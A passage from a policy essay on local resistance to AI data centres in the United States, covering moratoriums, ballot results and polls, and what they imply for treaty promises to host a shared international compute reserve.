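A local government may pause data centre development because its rules aren't ready, not because it is hostile. Officials in Orange County, Florida, wanted time because their rules had no land-use category for AI data centres, so the county approved a 12-month moratorium on 1 December. The commissioner who had proposed it told Central Florida Public Media that she voted against it by mistake (*How an Orange County commissioner ended up voting against her own data center moratorium*, 2026). She had wanted to remove a clause that lets commissioners waive the moratorium, because Florida's voters had just cut local revenue from property tax and she feared that counties short of cash would find a data centre's taxes hard to refuse.

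These votes will stop few projects that already have permits, because state law often protects existing approvals. The owners of those projects will probably benefit, according to the National Law Review, since tenants will have fewer new sites to choose from. Microsoft applied to build a data centre in Aurora, Colorado, hours before a moratorium took effect in November, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026).

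Refusal can also be expensive. WYSO's *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers* (2026) reports that a developer is suing Urbana over earlier restrictions and has offered the city $50 million to let it build, and that losing in court could cost the city more than $100 million. It also reports that voters in nearby Piqua removed three city commissioners a year after the commission used an emergency procedure to approve a $1 billion site for Meta.

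These results are some evidence for Gartzke and Naoi's worry about capture. Technology companies and their allies lost nearly everywhere that voters decided directly, although a campaign group quoted by Capital B estimates that they outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. They had done better with officials, as in Piqua. If that pattern holds, companies should prefer decisions by a distant body to referendums. But the comparison is uneven, because citizens started more than half of the measures, presumably in places where opposition was already strong.

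### What the polls measure

Opposition extends beyond the towns that voted. An August survey by the news site Heatmap found that 75 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities (The New Republic, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them*, 2026). In an ABC News poll, 72 per cent opposed building them in their own community and 66 per cent opposed building more anywhere in the country (American Journal News, *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*, 2026). The small gap between the ABC figures suggests that most opponents don't simply want the data centres built elsewhere.

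Public opinion on data centres may still change. In Marquette Law School's polls of Wisconsin voters, the share who thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits rose from 55 per cent in October 2025 to 70 per cent in February 2026, the biggest shift on any issue in the poll's 14 years. The poll's director attributed this largely to the issue being new, and voters who changed their minds within four months could do so again.

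None of these questions covered international rules or shared compute, so the answers are weak evidence of opinion on either. A voter who opposes a nearby data centre might support a treaty that limits large data centres but resent one that requires the country to host them. CBS News's exit poll does suggest that views on local data centres are linked to views on AI in general. Most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and these voters opposed local data centres, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to them.

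Surveys about an international AI agency can mislead for a similar reason, because people can easily agree that countries should cooperate on AI safety when the question mentions no drawbacks. A question that also mentioned foreign inspectors, higher taxes or giving China a vote would better show whether support would survive a ratification debate. Even then, respondents would be judging a sentence or two, whereas voters in Ohio had a specific proposal and months of debate to consider.

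### What a promise to host is worth

Suppose the United States signs a treaty promising to host a third of a shared compute reserve, and the chosen county refuses planning permission. The United States would still owe the other members a data centre, regardless of its domestic law. The other members might get compensation or withhold a benefit, but neither would give them any computing capacity.

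Congress could probably override the county. In 1920 the Supreme Court upheld a federal law protecting migratory birds, passed to carry out a treaty with Britain, although Missouri argued that the matter belonged to the states. The political obstacles look greater than the legal ones. Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) judged even state governments unlikely to overrule local refusals, because data centres are so unpopular. According to *NTIA Adviser Floats Data Center Guidance for States* (Saxena, 2026), a federal official who works on the issue has discussed only guidance that each state could adopt or ignore. The permitting law that President Trump signed on 3 December removes one cause of delay by speeding up power plants and other energy projects, but it does not help a data centre that has no site.

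The federal government can also use its own land, but the Boulder City case shows that this may not be quick. While the city was considering one data centre on its land, the developer asked the Bureau of Land Management for permission to build on federal land nearby. The bureau agreed in June 2026 without a new environmental review, according to KVNF's opinion piece. An appeals board halted the approval in September, and the matter went back to the bureau in October. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have proposed bills to ban data centres on public land.

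Other countries give local councils less power. In Britain, for example, ministers can take over a council's planning decision. A British promise to host might therefore be more reliable than an American one, but British residents would have less say.

A government could prepare several sites in case some refuse. If each county had a 40 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one of three would be

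1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 per cent.

In practice, refusals spread. A statewide coalition in Ohio helped more than a dozen communities write their ballot measures and now hopes to amend the state constitution. If one campaign can turn all three counties against the project, the chance falls back towards 40 per cent.

A treaty would be more dependable if a country could offer a site only after the local authority had approved it, and received host benefits only once the machines were running. The local authority would then have bargaining power before the treaty was signed, when it could still ask for lower bills, a limit on water use or a share of the computing time. Negotiations would take longer and some governments would have no site to offer, but the other members would know which promises were backed by an approved site.
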